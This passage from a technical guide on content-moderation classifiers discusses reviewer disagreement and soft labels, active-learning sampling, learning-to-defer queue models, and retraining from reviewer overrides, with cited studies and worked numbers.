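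On a platform that automatically removes posts scoring 0.95 or higher, a model trained on the majority label may end up removing these jokes without giving reviewers a chance to object. A model trained on the soft label would keep sending them to reviewers. If the first model scored a thousand such jokes at 0.99, its scores would imply about ten wrong removals, but a randomly chosen reviewer would have kept about 300 of them.

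The right label depends on why the three reviewers disagreed. Resnick and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a split vote. If the rule has a right answer for every post, a split means the violation is hard to detect. If it doesn't, a post that 60% of people would remove is a milder violation than one that 90% would remove.

Suppose there is a right answer, and ten reviewers each get it wrong 5% of the time, independently. Each vote then changes the odds by a factor of 19, so a 7–3 split multiplies the odds in favor of the majority's answer by 19⁴, or about 130,000. The label should be almost exactly 1, not 0.7. But these reviewers would cast three or more wrong votes on only about 1% of posts. If 7–3 splits are common, independent mistakes at that rate can't explain them.

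A log with one review per post can preserve the split among reviewers by accident. Suppose 70% of reviewers would give a certain kind of joke the label 1 and the rest would give it 0. If randomly assigned reviewers each judge one of a thousand such jokes, about 700 jokes get the label 1. A model that trains on all these reviews and can't tell the jokes apart learns a score of 0.7. If the platform instead takes the majority vote of three reviewers on each joke, 78% of the jokes get the label 1, and with nine reviewers 90% do. The extra reviews make the model more overconfident unless the team keeps the individual votes.

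Soft labels from small panels are imprecise. Three reviewers would all agree on 37% of posts where opinion is really split 70 to 30. Soft labels also leave out who disagreed. The three who would keep the joke might have nothing in common, or they might be the only reviewers who belong to the religion.

### A separate output for each reviewer

If the log stores each vote with the reviewer's ID, a model can learn how individual reviewers judge. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, most of them labelled for hate speech by three of 18 annotators. Their model has shared layers that process the text and a separate output for each annotator. A majority vote among the 18 predictions gives the final decision.

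This model reached an F1 of 59.5 (out of 100), compared with 57.3 for one trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes and produced an F1 of only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

The separate outputs also helped identify contested posts, because the split among them matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. When the model wrongly predicted hate speech, its outputs were usually divided, so a platform could send those posts to human reviewers instead of acting on them automatically.

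Results on six emotions in Reddit posts were mixed, and most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The separate outputs beat majority training on two emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four with only the 53 who had each labelled more than 1,000 posts. The method would therefore suit a stable team of reviewers better than one with high turnover.

Belay and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed per person by grouping annotators who tend to agree. They calculate each pair's agreement on the posts both have labelled, form a few groups, usually three, and give each group its own output. On 13 hate-speech datasets, mostly in African languages, average F1 was 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

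Three datasets account for about three quarters of that gain. The largest improvement was in isiZulu, from 21.0 to 89.7. Only three people labelled that dataset, so each was a group of one. All three agreed on 81% of posts, so a majority vote can't have discarded much, and the score of 21.0 looks more like a failed training run than the effect of losing minority views. The average gain on the other ten datasets was about four points, and in Twi the method did slightly worse.

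Both papers test the final decision against a majority vote. Their results show that keeping individual votes can help predict the majority, but they don't show that minorities get better decisions.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator decide whose predicted votes to use by allotting jury seats to annotators with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly draws annotators to fill those seats, predicts how each would vote, averages the votes within each jury, and takes the median of the averages.

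Suppose 10% of a platform's reviewers speak a dialect, and 90% of those reviewers would flag a certain insult in that dialect, compared with 20% of the others. A jury that mirrors the whole team would give the insult a score of 0.27. If dialect speakers held half the seats, the score would be 0.55, enough to flag the post at a threshold of 0.5. The operator has to choose the jury's mix openly, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the mix depends on who was hired.

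The jurors' votes are predicted, so the platform still needs enough real labels from dialect speakers to make those predictions accurate. It may also need demographic information that its reviewers may not want to give. Gordon and colleagues found that demographic features added little to predictions of toxicity ratings, so some uses need only reviewer IDs.

### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

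A platform can also use predicted votes to decide when to ask more people. Researchers have twice asked moderators to re-judge old comments from large Reddit communities, and 26% and 28% of the new judgments differed from the original outcome. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) predicts how each moderator on a team would decide a case and recommends a panel when they are likely to disagree. Its model takes the comment and a moderator's ID as input. It can train on ordinary logs, where most cases have only one decision, because it learns each moderator's habits across different comments.

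The researchers first used a dataset of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five toxicity ratings. They trained the model on three quarters of the comments and simulated panels on a separate 15%. One randomly chosen rater made the first decision. If the case went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The best method sent a case to a panel when the first decision differed from the predicted majority. When just over 30% of cases went to panels, final decisions matched the five-rater majority about as often as when every case did.

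The second test was closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers judged comments against a Reddit community's rule against rudeness, giving one label to each of 3,280 comments and several to each of 200 test comments. Panels had to cover about 60% of cases to give the same benefit as in the first test. The model identified contentious comments with 62% accuracy, about the same as the crowdworkers. Koshy and colleagues didn't establish how much of the decline from the first test came from single labels rather than the smaller dataset or the different task.

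Sending the most contentious cases to panels did little to improve consistency. If 60% of a team would remove a comment, one moderator gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a panel of three gives it only 65% of the time. Such panels are better for finding out which parts of a rule divide the team.

The final version of the model was trained on 3,369 real moderation decisions. Six moderators from other communities tried it on copies of real cases, but no community has used it in live moderation. Five of the six said they would consider a panel when the model's predictions differed from their view. Some also skipped the panel when the predictions matched their view, which could hide a disagreement that the model failed to predict. The moderators mostly said the predictions didn't change their decisions, but people may not notice their own anchoring. In live moderation, moderators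 also choose which cases to take, so a log of their decisions may reveal little about how they would judge the cases they avoid.

Using a model's own uncertainty takes less data than predicting individual votes, but this simpler signal can fail. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared human disagreement with the uncertainty of four small language models, of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated posts from four datasets for hate speech, unacceptability, offensiveness or violence. The study used conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a prediction is compared with examples held out for calibration.

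The models were generally more uncertain when annotators disagreed more. But they sometimes chose a rating that no annotator had given, which the paper calls a "ghost prediction", and larger models were more confident in these predictions than smaller models were. A platform that sends a panel only the posts its model is uncertain about would miss confident decisions that none of its reviewers would have made.

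Lai and colleagues also compared the models with groups of annotators. Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar to the models, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar. About 21% to 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators closest to a model, compared with 28% to 29% of these women. The men were the largest group, so a shortage of annotators doesn't explain the gap. But all these annotators came from one dataset, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers built the models' profiles from the other three datasets. When they built the profiles from the same dataset, the closest and furthest groups varied between models.

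### How many reviewers a classifier is worth

If reviewers often disagree, no classifier can match all of them, so 80% agreement could be a poor result or close to the best possible. Resnick and colleagues propose comparing the classifier with panels of human raters. The classifier's rater equivalence is the smallest number of raters whose combined labels predict another rater's label as well as the classifier does.

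To calculate it, a team sets aside one rater's label for each post and combines the labels of k other raters into a probability that the set-aside label is "violation". For example, if posts with two "violation" votes and one "harmless" vote received another "violation" vote 90% of the time, the panel's prediction for such a post is 0.9. The team scores these predictions against the labels it set aside, repeats this for larger values of k, and finds the k at which the panel's score reaches the classifier's.

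On Wikipedia comments, a personal-attack classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, predicted as well as a panel of 4.24 raters before calibration and 7.63 after. A panel of 7.63 means eight raters on 63% of comments and seven on the rest. The estimate is imprecise because adding an eighth rater improves the prediction only slightly. A classifier for the credibility of news predicted less well than a single rater, with an equivalent panel size of 0.48.

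The single label set aside for testing is deliberate. Suppose 60% of raters would label each post in a test set a "violation", and a classifier flags every post. It would agree with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, but with the majority of a very large panel nearly 100% of the time. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores, unless the task has a right answer that the team can find out.

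One override should count for less when the classifier has a high rater equivalence. The calibrated Wikipedia classifier predicts the next rater's opinion better, on average, than one rater's label does, so a single disagreement is a weak reason to change it. But rater equivalence only measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels, so Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating it separately for different groups of raters. The labels should also come from blind reviews, to avoid anchoring.

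### Whether disagreement is a fault

Some people who design moderation systems would treat the seven-to-three split as a defect in the rule. In *CoPE*, a paper on a language model that applies written policies, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) say that platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, and that the policies reviewers follow are meant to be "black and white codes". Users can then expect the same treatment whoever reviews their posts, and a classifier has a consistent rule to learn. On this view, a soft label preserves a defect that the policy team should fix.

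Chakrabarti and Willner, who work for Zentropi, rewrite a policy until an automated labeller gives closely matching answers under two wordings (an F1 above 0.9). They accept that very subjective categories may not reach this level, but argue that the requirement makes policy writers state their criteria. The test shows only that one labeller interprets both wordings alike, and people from different backgrounds might still interpret them differently. The F1 of Zentropi's model was 91% on hate speech but 73% on harassment, and they don't know whether the data or the subject caused the difference.

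Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that harm has no single right measure, so a majority vote can discard the judgment of the people who know most about it. They cite a study of tweets about gangs in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Few crowdworkers come from these communities, so the majority would usually outvote those who do.

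Moderators differ about how much consistency matters. Six of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues first interviewed wanted consistent decisions. One who moderates political debates said people stop taking part if they don't feel fairly treated. Another thought a more diverse team could justify some inconsistency.

Strict rules are easiest to justify for enforcement, because whether a post stays up shouldn't depend on who is on shift. They are harder to justify for training data, because deleting the minority votes also deletes evidence that a rule works badly for some group. A platform can enforce one decision per post and still store every blind vote. If the dissent on some type of post comes mainly from one group of reviewers, a more precise rule may get everyone to give the same answer, but the policy team still has to decide whose view of the harm the rule should follow.

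## Choosing which items people should review

A training set made up of whatever reached the review queue can be poor, even if the platform's rule is clear and its reviewers are careful. Platforms order these queues to limit harm, not to teach the classifier anything new. In the running example, none of the month's 8,000 labels comes from the 992,000 posts that the classifier passed.

The alternative is active learning, in which a team chooses items to label based on how much their labels should improve the model. Usually a team trains a model on the labels it has, uses the model to pick a batch of unlabelled items, has people label the batch, and retrains. To compare ways of picking the batch, suppose the example's million posts have these scores and the threshold is 0.5.

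| Score | Posts | Violations | Share that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 7,000 | 6,650 | 95% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3,000 | 900 | 30% |
| Below 0.2 | 989,000 | 1,900 | 0.2% |

The 1,900 violations in the bottom row are confident misses, because the classifier scores them as probably harmless. They make up about two thirds of the 2,800 misses.

### What each sampling method finds

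| Method | Posts it picks | Violations per 1,000 reviews | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-score | Scores of 0.8 and above | 950 | Violations the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Uncertainty | Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 | About 360 | Confident mistakes in both directions |
| Random | Any post, with equal chances | About 10, including 2 confident misses | Rare kinds of violation, unless the sample is huge |
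| Diversity | Posts unlike each other, or unlike those already labelled | Depends on how the model represents posts | Violations that resemble harmless posts it has already labelled |

High-score sampling can collect examples of a rare class with little labelling effort. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, used it when a model did badly on "negative" and "neutral" comments. For each news channel, the model classified 50,000 comments, and annotators labelled the 150 it had most confidently classified as negative and the 150 it had most confidently classified as neutral. Retraining on the 900 new labels improved the model, especially on neutral comments. But like an ordinary review queue, this method mostly finds more of what the model can already detect.

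Uncertainty sampling picks the posts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model's predictions are least certain. Labeling these posts helps the model separate, say, crude jokes from attacks. But if the model confidently gives a coded insult a score of 0.02, reviewers never see it, because 4,000 posts rank ahead of it and another 4,000 arrive the next month.

Random sampling does reach such posts, but if reviewers sampled only from the bottom row, they would have to read about 520 posts to find each confident miss.

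Diversity sampling tries to cover the whole range of posts with fewer reviews. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that also reduces the reviews needed for enforcement. The system removes duplicate ads, groups the rest into clusters, has a language model review one ad per cluster, and applies its decision to the others. This depends on the ads in each cluster being alike, since one wrong decision spreads to the whole cluster. Some newer methods balance diversity against the expected usefulness of each item. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents one from Google with mathematical guarantees for both diversity and usefulness.

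### When the first labels leave out part of the problem

The choice of method matters most when the existing labels cover only some kinds of violation, as an override log's do. Silcock and Löwe (2026) created this situation in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. Their task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. The starting labels covered 50 harmless comments and 50 hateful comments aimed at Muslims. Eight active-learning methods and random sampling then chose further comments in batches of 100, and the researchers repeated each test 25 times.

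The test set contained 63 hateful comments about other religions. A classifier trained on comments chosen by uncertainty sampling identified about one of them (2%), fewer than with random sampling. With discriminative active learning, a diversity method, it identified 55%. This method trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that the second model rates most likely to be unlabelled. It does not use the classifier's predictions of whether comments are hateful.

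That independence from the classifier's predictions seems to be what helped. Silcock and Löwe also tried two variants that used those predictions to balance each batch between hateful and harmless comments, and both recovered fewer of the omitted groups. A classifier whose training examples of hate speech are all anti-Muslim is poor at finding other kinds.

Overall F1 scores didn't reveal the problem because they depend mostly on the largest groups. Discriminative active learning had no significant lead on F1, so a team comparing methods by F1 alone could have chosen one that ignored hatred of most religions. The result also depends on the task. When the researchers omitted sports stories from the starting labels of a news-sorting task, almost every method recovered them. No method solved the hate-speech task, where precision stayed below 20%.

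*On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019) suggests, as a compromise, drawing items at random but giving uncertain ones a higher chance. On 22 benchmark datasets with badly chosen starting labels, strict uncertainty sampling was more accurate on 13, but never by more than a percentage point. The weighted draw was more accurate on the other nine, and on one of them it reached 69%, compared with 55% for strict uncertainty sampling. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so a team that records those chances can weight each label by the inverse of its item's chance.

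The method would need adjusting for moderation, where confident scores far outnumber uncertain ones. Jethava measures uncertainty by entropy, so a post scoring 0.01 is about 8% as likely to be picked for review as one scoring 0.5. If all 989,000 posts in the bottom row scored 0.01, they would still make up more than 90% of the reviews. Squaring the weights would reduce this to roughly 60%. Jethava's formula has an exponent that allows this, but the experiments left it at 1.

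### OpenAI's three streams

OpenAI combined several of these methods for its 2022 moderation classifier. Markov and colleagues began each round by drawing a large random sample of production traffic, masking personal information and scoring the sample with the latest model. Three streams then selected items for labelling in parallel:

- a random stream, which kept part of the training data representative of real traffic
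- a high-score stream, which drew at random from items above a threshold in each category
- an uncertainty stream, which took the items scoring closest to 0.5 in each category.

The team merged the streams and used information attached to the samples to adjust the mix. It weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group with 100 times as many samples got only 10 times the weight. It also changed the balance between streams over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

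To test the approach, Markov and colleagues trained an initial model on 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production samples, the selection method chose about 2,000 of them, and annotators labelled those to train the next model. They ran this procedure once with the three streams and once with random sampling alone, and tested every model on the same set of about 5,500 production samples.

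| Category | Random sampling | Three streams |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| No undesired content | 96.57% | 59.54% |

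About 40% of the items chosen by the three streams contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. At those rates, 6,000 new labels would include about 2,400 undesired items instead of 200, and about 110 examples of self-harm instead of five. After three rounds, the model trained on the three streams had improved more in every category than the model trained on random items, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

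This is good evidence that random sampling alone wastes labels when violations are rare. It doesn't show which stream produced the gain, because the team tested all three together. It also doesn't show whether the model found kinds of violation that were missing from its first 6,000 examples, because the results are averages for whole categories. The team left out diversity sampling because of the computation it requires. For some subcategories, even several rounds of active learning found very few examples, so the team had GPT-3 write some and sent those to annotators too.

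### Fewer labels from better-informed people

Language models have since changed how many labels a team needs. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method that Google uses to find unsafe ads. A language model labels a large set of ads, given only a written description of the problem, such as clickbait. Software then clusters the "clickbait" and "benign" ads separately. Where the two sets of clusters overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If the experts can't review all the pairs, they start with those that cover more of the range of ads. The method thus uses both uncertainty and diversity to choose ads for review.

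The team randomly splits the expert labels between training and testing, then repeats the cycle until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang compared models trained on 250 to 450 of these examples with models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The table gives each model's agreement with experts, measured by kappa.

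| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The smaller model's agreement with the experts barely improved, although it matched the old result with far fewer labels. The larger model improved a lot but stayed well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. These experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of about 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production.

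The improvement may also come from using experts to label the ads, not only from better selection. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41, and about 95% of them were "benign", compared with 60% in the curated sets. Krause and Chang didn't test expert labels on randomly chosen ads, which would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of expertise. They report that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when the experts' agreement exceeds 0.8. If a platform's reviewers agree less than that, 450 labels probably won't be enough.

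The method can also overlook ads that the model confidently but wrongly labels benign. It looks for similar ads with different labels, so if the model labels every ad in a new scam "benign", no pairs form and experts don't see any of those ads.

### When reviewers have limited time

Experiments on active learning usually count the labels used but not the other work reviewers could have done in that time. On a platform, the same people label training data and enforce the rules. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan this work, including how to divide reviewers' time between labelling and enforcement. The simulator rates the value of each review by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort involved, using the post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it.

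Small changes in workload can have large effects on waiting times. In one illustration, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the share of available reviewer time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Sending reviewers extra items to label for classifier training therefore delays enforcement unless the plan leaves reviewers some spare time.

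*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) measured how labelling affects the total number of job applications people must read when a tool ranks them. In simulations with 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant, a committee labelled 120 and then read down the ranking until it had found 95% of the relevant ones. It read 207 CVs in total when the 120 were chosen at random and 245 when they were chosen by uncertainty sampling, compared with 196 when it labelled none beforehand.

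The problem came mainly from uncertainty sampling rather than the ranking. The committee had read 120 CVs chosen by uncertainty sampling, and only 22 were relevant, so it still had to find 121 more to reach its target of 143. Even a perfect ranking would have brought the total to 241 CVs read. These figures don't carry over directly to moderation, because moderators don't have to find 95% of violations before they stop, and violations are much rarer than relevant CVs. But each review of an uncertain post that turns out to be harmless still takes time from removing something harmful.

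Learning to defer is the study of systems that can pass an item to a person instead of deciding themselves. The simplest version assigns a fixed penalty to each review. If the penalty for a wrong decision is ten times the penalty for a review, the system should defer any post with a calibrated score between 0.1 and 0.9, since its chance of being wrong on such a post is more than one in ten. Later methods allow for human error. They train the classifier and the deferral rule together, counting the classifier's mistakes on the items it keeps and people's mistakes on the rest.

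Most of this work assumes a fixed set of labelled data and a reviewer who is always available. On a platform, sending one post to a reviewer makes other posts wait, and the system gets labels only for the posts it sends.

### A model with a queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, include both effects. Time in their model runs in short periods, with at most one new post in each. The system makes three decisions:

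- classification: whether to keep the new post up or remove it for now
- admission: whether to put it in the queue for human review
- scheduling: which waiting post a reviewer should see next.

A review reveals whether the post was harmful, corrects the first decision if necessary and adds a label to the training data, but only once the post reaches the front of the queue. Users view each post only during its lifetime, which is a limited number of periods, so a late review prevents less harm.

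If every post goes to reviewers and they can't keep up, the queue grows until they are reviewing posts that nobody views any more. Without any review, every misjudged post stays uncorrected. A fixed score threshold can send reviewers too many posts or too few as traffic and staffing change.

Lykouris and Weng's basic rule compares the benefit of a review with the length of the queue. The system sorts posts into K types by their features. For type k, let ℓₖ be the lifetime, rₖ the average loss per period from leaving a post to the classifier, and Qₖ the number of posts of that type already waiting. The rule admits a new post if

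β × rₖ × ℓₖ ≥ Qₖ,

where β sets the balance between mistakes and delay. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the type with the largest value of μₖQₖ, where μₖ is how quickly they can review that type.

The system doesn't know rₖ at the start. A standard solution is optimism, which means using the highest value of rₖ consistent with the labels so far. Types with few labels then look more worth reviewing, and each review narrows the range of possible values.

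**Why optimism isn't enough.** In one of the paper's simulations, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Texts have a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos 1,000. Both take the same time to review, and β is about 0.007. For texts, rₖ is 0.5, so the system admits them until about 36 are waiting. Texts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, so that queue stays nearly full. The system has no labels for videos, so it assumes the highest possible loss, 1, but it admits only about eight because their lifetime is short. Reviewers always take from the longer queue, so they never reach a video in 100,000 periods.

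With no labels for videos, the system's estimate of their harm stays at zero and it leaves all of them up. Lykouris and Weng prove that, in a similar case, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of periods. Each choice the rule makes is defensible at the time, because reviewing a text prevents more harm than reviewing a video, but the rule doesn't account for how the label on one video would improve the system's estimates for every later video.

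**The label-driven queue.** Their solution adds a second queue that holds at most one post. For each new post, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Estimate the average harm of posts of this type from past reviews, counting harmless posts as negative. Remove the post if the average is above zero, and otherwise keep it up.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for that average. If it extends below −γ and above γ, where γ is a small margin, the system can't yet tell whether this type is harmful on the whole. If the label-driven queue is empty, put the post there.
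3. Otherwise, apply the optimistic admission rule to decide whether the post joins the ordinary queue.
4. When choosing what to review, take the post in the label-driven queue first. If there is none, choose from the ordinary queue as before.
5. When the review is finished, add the label to the data.

In the simulation, this algorithm learned early that videos were mostly harmful. Its advantage over the optimistic rule was largest when videos had moderately short lifetimes. Misjudging a video matters little if it lasts only a moment, and the optimistic rule also reviews videos that last about as long as texts.

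A score of 0.5 may mean that the system has seen too few posts of this type, or that half of them really are harmful. Uncertainty sampling treats both cases alike. The label-driven queue instead uses a confidence interval, which narrows as labels accumulate, so the queue eventually stops selecting evenly split types for review. It also selects types with few labels even if their current estimate is low, which gives it a chance of catching harmful posts that the classifier confidently scored as safe and that uncertainty sampling would miss.

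**The guarantee.** Regret is the loss beyond that of a benchmark which knows how harmful each type is and reviews the posts it admits without delay, within the reviewers' capacity. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that shrink faster with T, the average regret per period is at most

w√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T.

Here ℓ is the longest lifetime, and w is the number of periods over which the benchmark may average its use of reviewers. The term with √T is the regret from learning, which disappears over time. The other term is the regret from queueing, which remains however long the system runs. Under fixed rules, regret can grow in proportion to ℓ, so it can quadruple when posts last four times as long. With this algorithm, the regret from queueing only doubles.

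The guarantee requires reviewers to always label correctly. If they all misread the same dialect, the interval narrows around the wrong answer and the algorithm stops requesting reviews. The guarantee also requires that the harmfulness of each type never changes, so a phrase that becomes an insult after the system has classified it as harmless isn't prioritized for review. A platform could let old labels expire to widen the interval again. It should also cap the share of reviewers' time that the label-driven queue can use, because a new post can take a slot soon after it becomes free.

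### Congested experts

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies a related problem. A language model answers each question and reports one of K confidence levels, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for an expert. The system has to estimate the model's accuracy at each level, using only questions that an expert has finished reviewing.

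If each answer's chance of being right were known, the best policy would be to send the answer to a reviewer whenever that chance fell below a threshold that depends on the backlog. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of 0.25. If there were no penalty for waiting, the system should send every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. As the queue grows, each extra question delays others, so the threshold falls.

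Their algorithm, KL-PBD, estimates the model's accuracy at each level pessimistically, using the lowest value that the labels so far make plausible. Like Lykouris and Weng's optimism about the value of review, this sends more items to people while labels are scarce. Using the plain average of the labels instead risks the permanent error that Jiang and colleagues' greedy learner made. If the model is right 60% of the time at some level, there is a 22% chance that the first three answers reviewed are all correct, and the system would then accept every later answer at that level.

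Over T rounds, KL-PBD's total regret is at most about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If every level's accuracy is at least γ away from any threshold it could be compared with, the regret is of order K·log(T)/γ. The regret per question therefore falls towards zero. In Lykouris and Weng's model the loss from queueing remains, because their benchmark has no queueing delay, whereas Saketos and colleagues compare KL-PBD with the best policy that faces the same queue.

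They tested KL-PBD in simulations built from two small language models' answers to mathematics and medical questions. Confidence was the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of KL-PBD on these questions. On the mathematics questions, where the scores were more informative, that policy was competitive with the standard version.

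Moderation scores can be misleading in the same way, but the comparison is limited by the assumptions that the experts are always right and that the model never changes. A platform that retrains its classifier on the reviews would have to re-estimate the accuracy of each score level after every update.

### Dividing 10,000 reviews a day

Suppose the example platform has grown, so that the million posts in the first table now arrive every day, and its staff can review 10,000 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume posts stay up unless a reviewer removes them and reviewers make no mistakes. The platform might divide the day's reviews like this.

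| Share | Drawn from | Reviews | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent harm | All 7,000 posts scoring 0.8 or more, the most severe and most viewed first | 7,000 | 6,650 |
| Uncertain items | A random half of the 4,000 posts scoring 0.2 to 0.8 | 2,000 | About 725 |
| Random items | The 989,000 posts scoring below 0.2 | 1,000 | About 2 |

Without urgent reviews, the platform could move those 7,000 reviews to the other two groups. Reviewers would finish the uncertain posts and read 5,000 more low-scoring ones, which would turn up about 735 additional violations. But the 6,650 highest-scoring violations would stay up. The platform would also stop learning about confident false flags, which make up the other 350 posts in the urgent group. If the classifier started scoring a new kind of joke at 0.95, reviewers wouldn't see those posts, so no label would correct the error.

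If the team reviewed no uncertain items and moved these 2,000 reviews to random ones, it would find about four more confident misses but lose 725 violations near the threshold. The training data would contain clear violations and mostly ordinary posts, with almost no borderline cases, which are the hardest cases for the classifier. The classifier would therefore learn little about them, and the team would have little evidence for moving the threshold.

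**No random reviews.** This cut would leave the log with no labels from 98.9% of the platform's posts. It is the most tempting cut because using the 1,000 reviews on uncertain posts instead would find about 360 more violations a day and lose only two. With the random share, reviewers find about 58 confident misses a month, enough to estimate roughly that 1,900 occur each day. If a new coded insult doubled that daily number, reviewers would find about 115 a month. Without the random share, the number of violations found would stay the same, and the next classifier would learn nothing about the insult.

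Because the team selects randomly within the uncertain group, every post has a known chance of review: 1 for high-scoring posts, 0.5 for uncertain ones and about 0.001 for the rest. The team can therefore weight the labels to represent all million posts, which it couldn't do if reviewers chose the uncertain posts themselves.

The right proportions depend on the platform. A platform that automatically removes very high-scoring posts could review only a sample of them and use the time saved to review the other groups. During an election or a violent attack, urgent posts might need nearly all the reviewers. The platform should still keep a minimum number of random reviews even then, because new kinds of violation are most likely to appear when the news changes quickly.

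## Updating the classifier's weights from overrides

Once people have reviewed a suitable mix of posts, engineers can use the labels to change the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that turn a post into a score. Suppose the platform in the running example ends the month with its 8,000 reviewed flags and a random audit of 2,000 unflagged posts. An update then takes seven steps:

1. Collect the overrides, the confirmed flags and the audited posts, and label each post with the last human decision on it. If reviewers made no mistakes, this gives 800 cleared flags, 7,200 confirmed flags, five or six misses and about 1,994 harmless audited posts.
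2. Remove duplicates. If users reposted one harmless meme 300 times and the classifier flagged every copy, that meme would account for more than a third of the month's overrides.
3. Weight each post by the inverse of its review probability, and give doubtful labels less influence, for example by using soft labels.
4. Mix in labelled posts from earlier months.
5. Train the new model on most of this data, and set the rest aside.
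6. Recalibrate the scores on data the model hasn't trained on, and choose new thresholds.
7. Compare the new model with the current one on further unseen posts, and keep the current one unless the new one is better.

Duplicates can also spoil the comparison in step 7. *Persona Guardrail (2026)*, which describes a filter for AI agents, keeps near-copies and variants of the same attack campaign together when it splits its data. Otherwise, engineers could tune a change on one copy and test it on another.

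### What a model learns from overrides alone

Confirmed flags are worth including in the training set, even though the classifier already gets those posts right. If reviewers make no mistakes, they override a flag only when the post is harmless, and override a pass only when the post breaks the rule. In a training set of overrides alone, every label is therefore the opposite of the old classifier's decision.

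A new model flexible enough to reconstruct the old classifier's decisions could fit the data perfectly by reversing them all. In the running example, it would pass the 8,000 posts that the old classifier flagged and flag the other 992,000, giving it 28% recall and 0.28% precision.

Training briefly from the current weights won't cause a complete reversal, but each training step pushes the model toward one. The confirmed flags prevent this by keeping the scores of real attacks high.

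A team can still emphasise the model's errors if it includes counterexamples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its guardrail, a classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new topic, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples cover that topic too. The system then shifts the mix of harmful and harmless examples to correct the current guardrail's bias. Reversing that shift made the updated guardrail worse.

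### Correcting scores for the training mix

Teams often train on a much higher share of violations than live traffic contains, which makes the resulting scores too high for that traffic. The correction comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a post with features x breaks the rule as

odds = [P(x | violation) / P(x | harmless)] × prior odds.

The prior odds are the share of posts that break the rule divided by the share that don't. Suppose the team drew its violations at random from all violations, and its harmless posts at random from all harmless posts. The ratio in brackets is then the same in the training set as on the platform, and only the prior odds differ. Therefore,

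true odds = model's odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds).

If half of the training examples break the rule, the training prior odds are 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the true prior odds are 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, so the team has to divide the model's odds by 99.

| Raw score | Model's odds | Corrected odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
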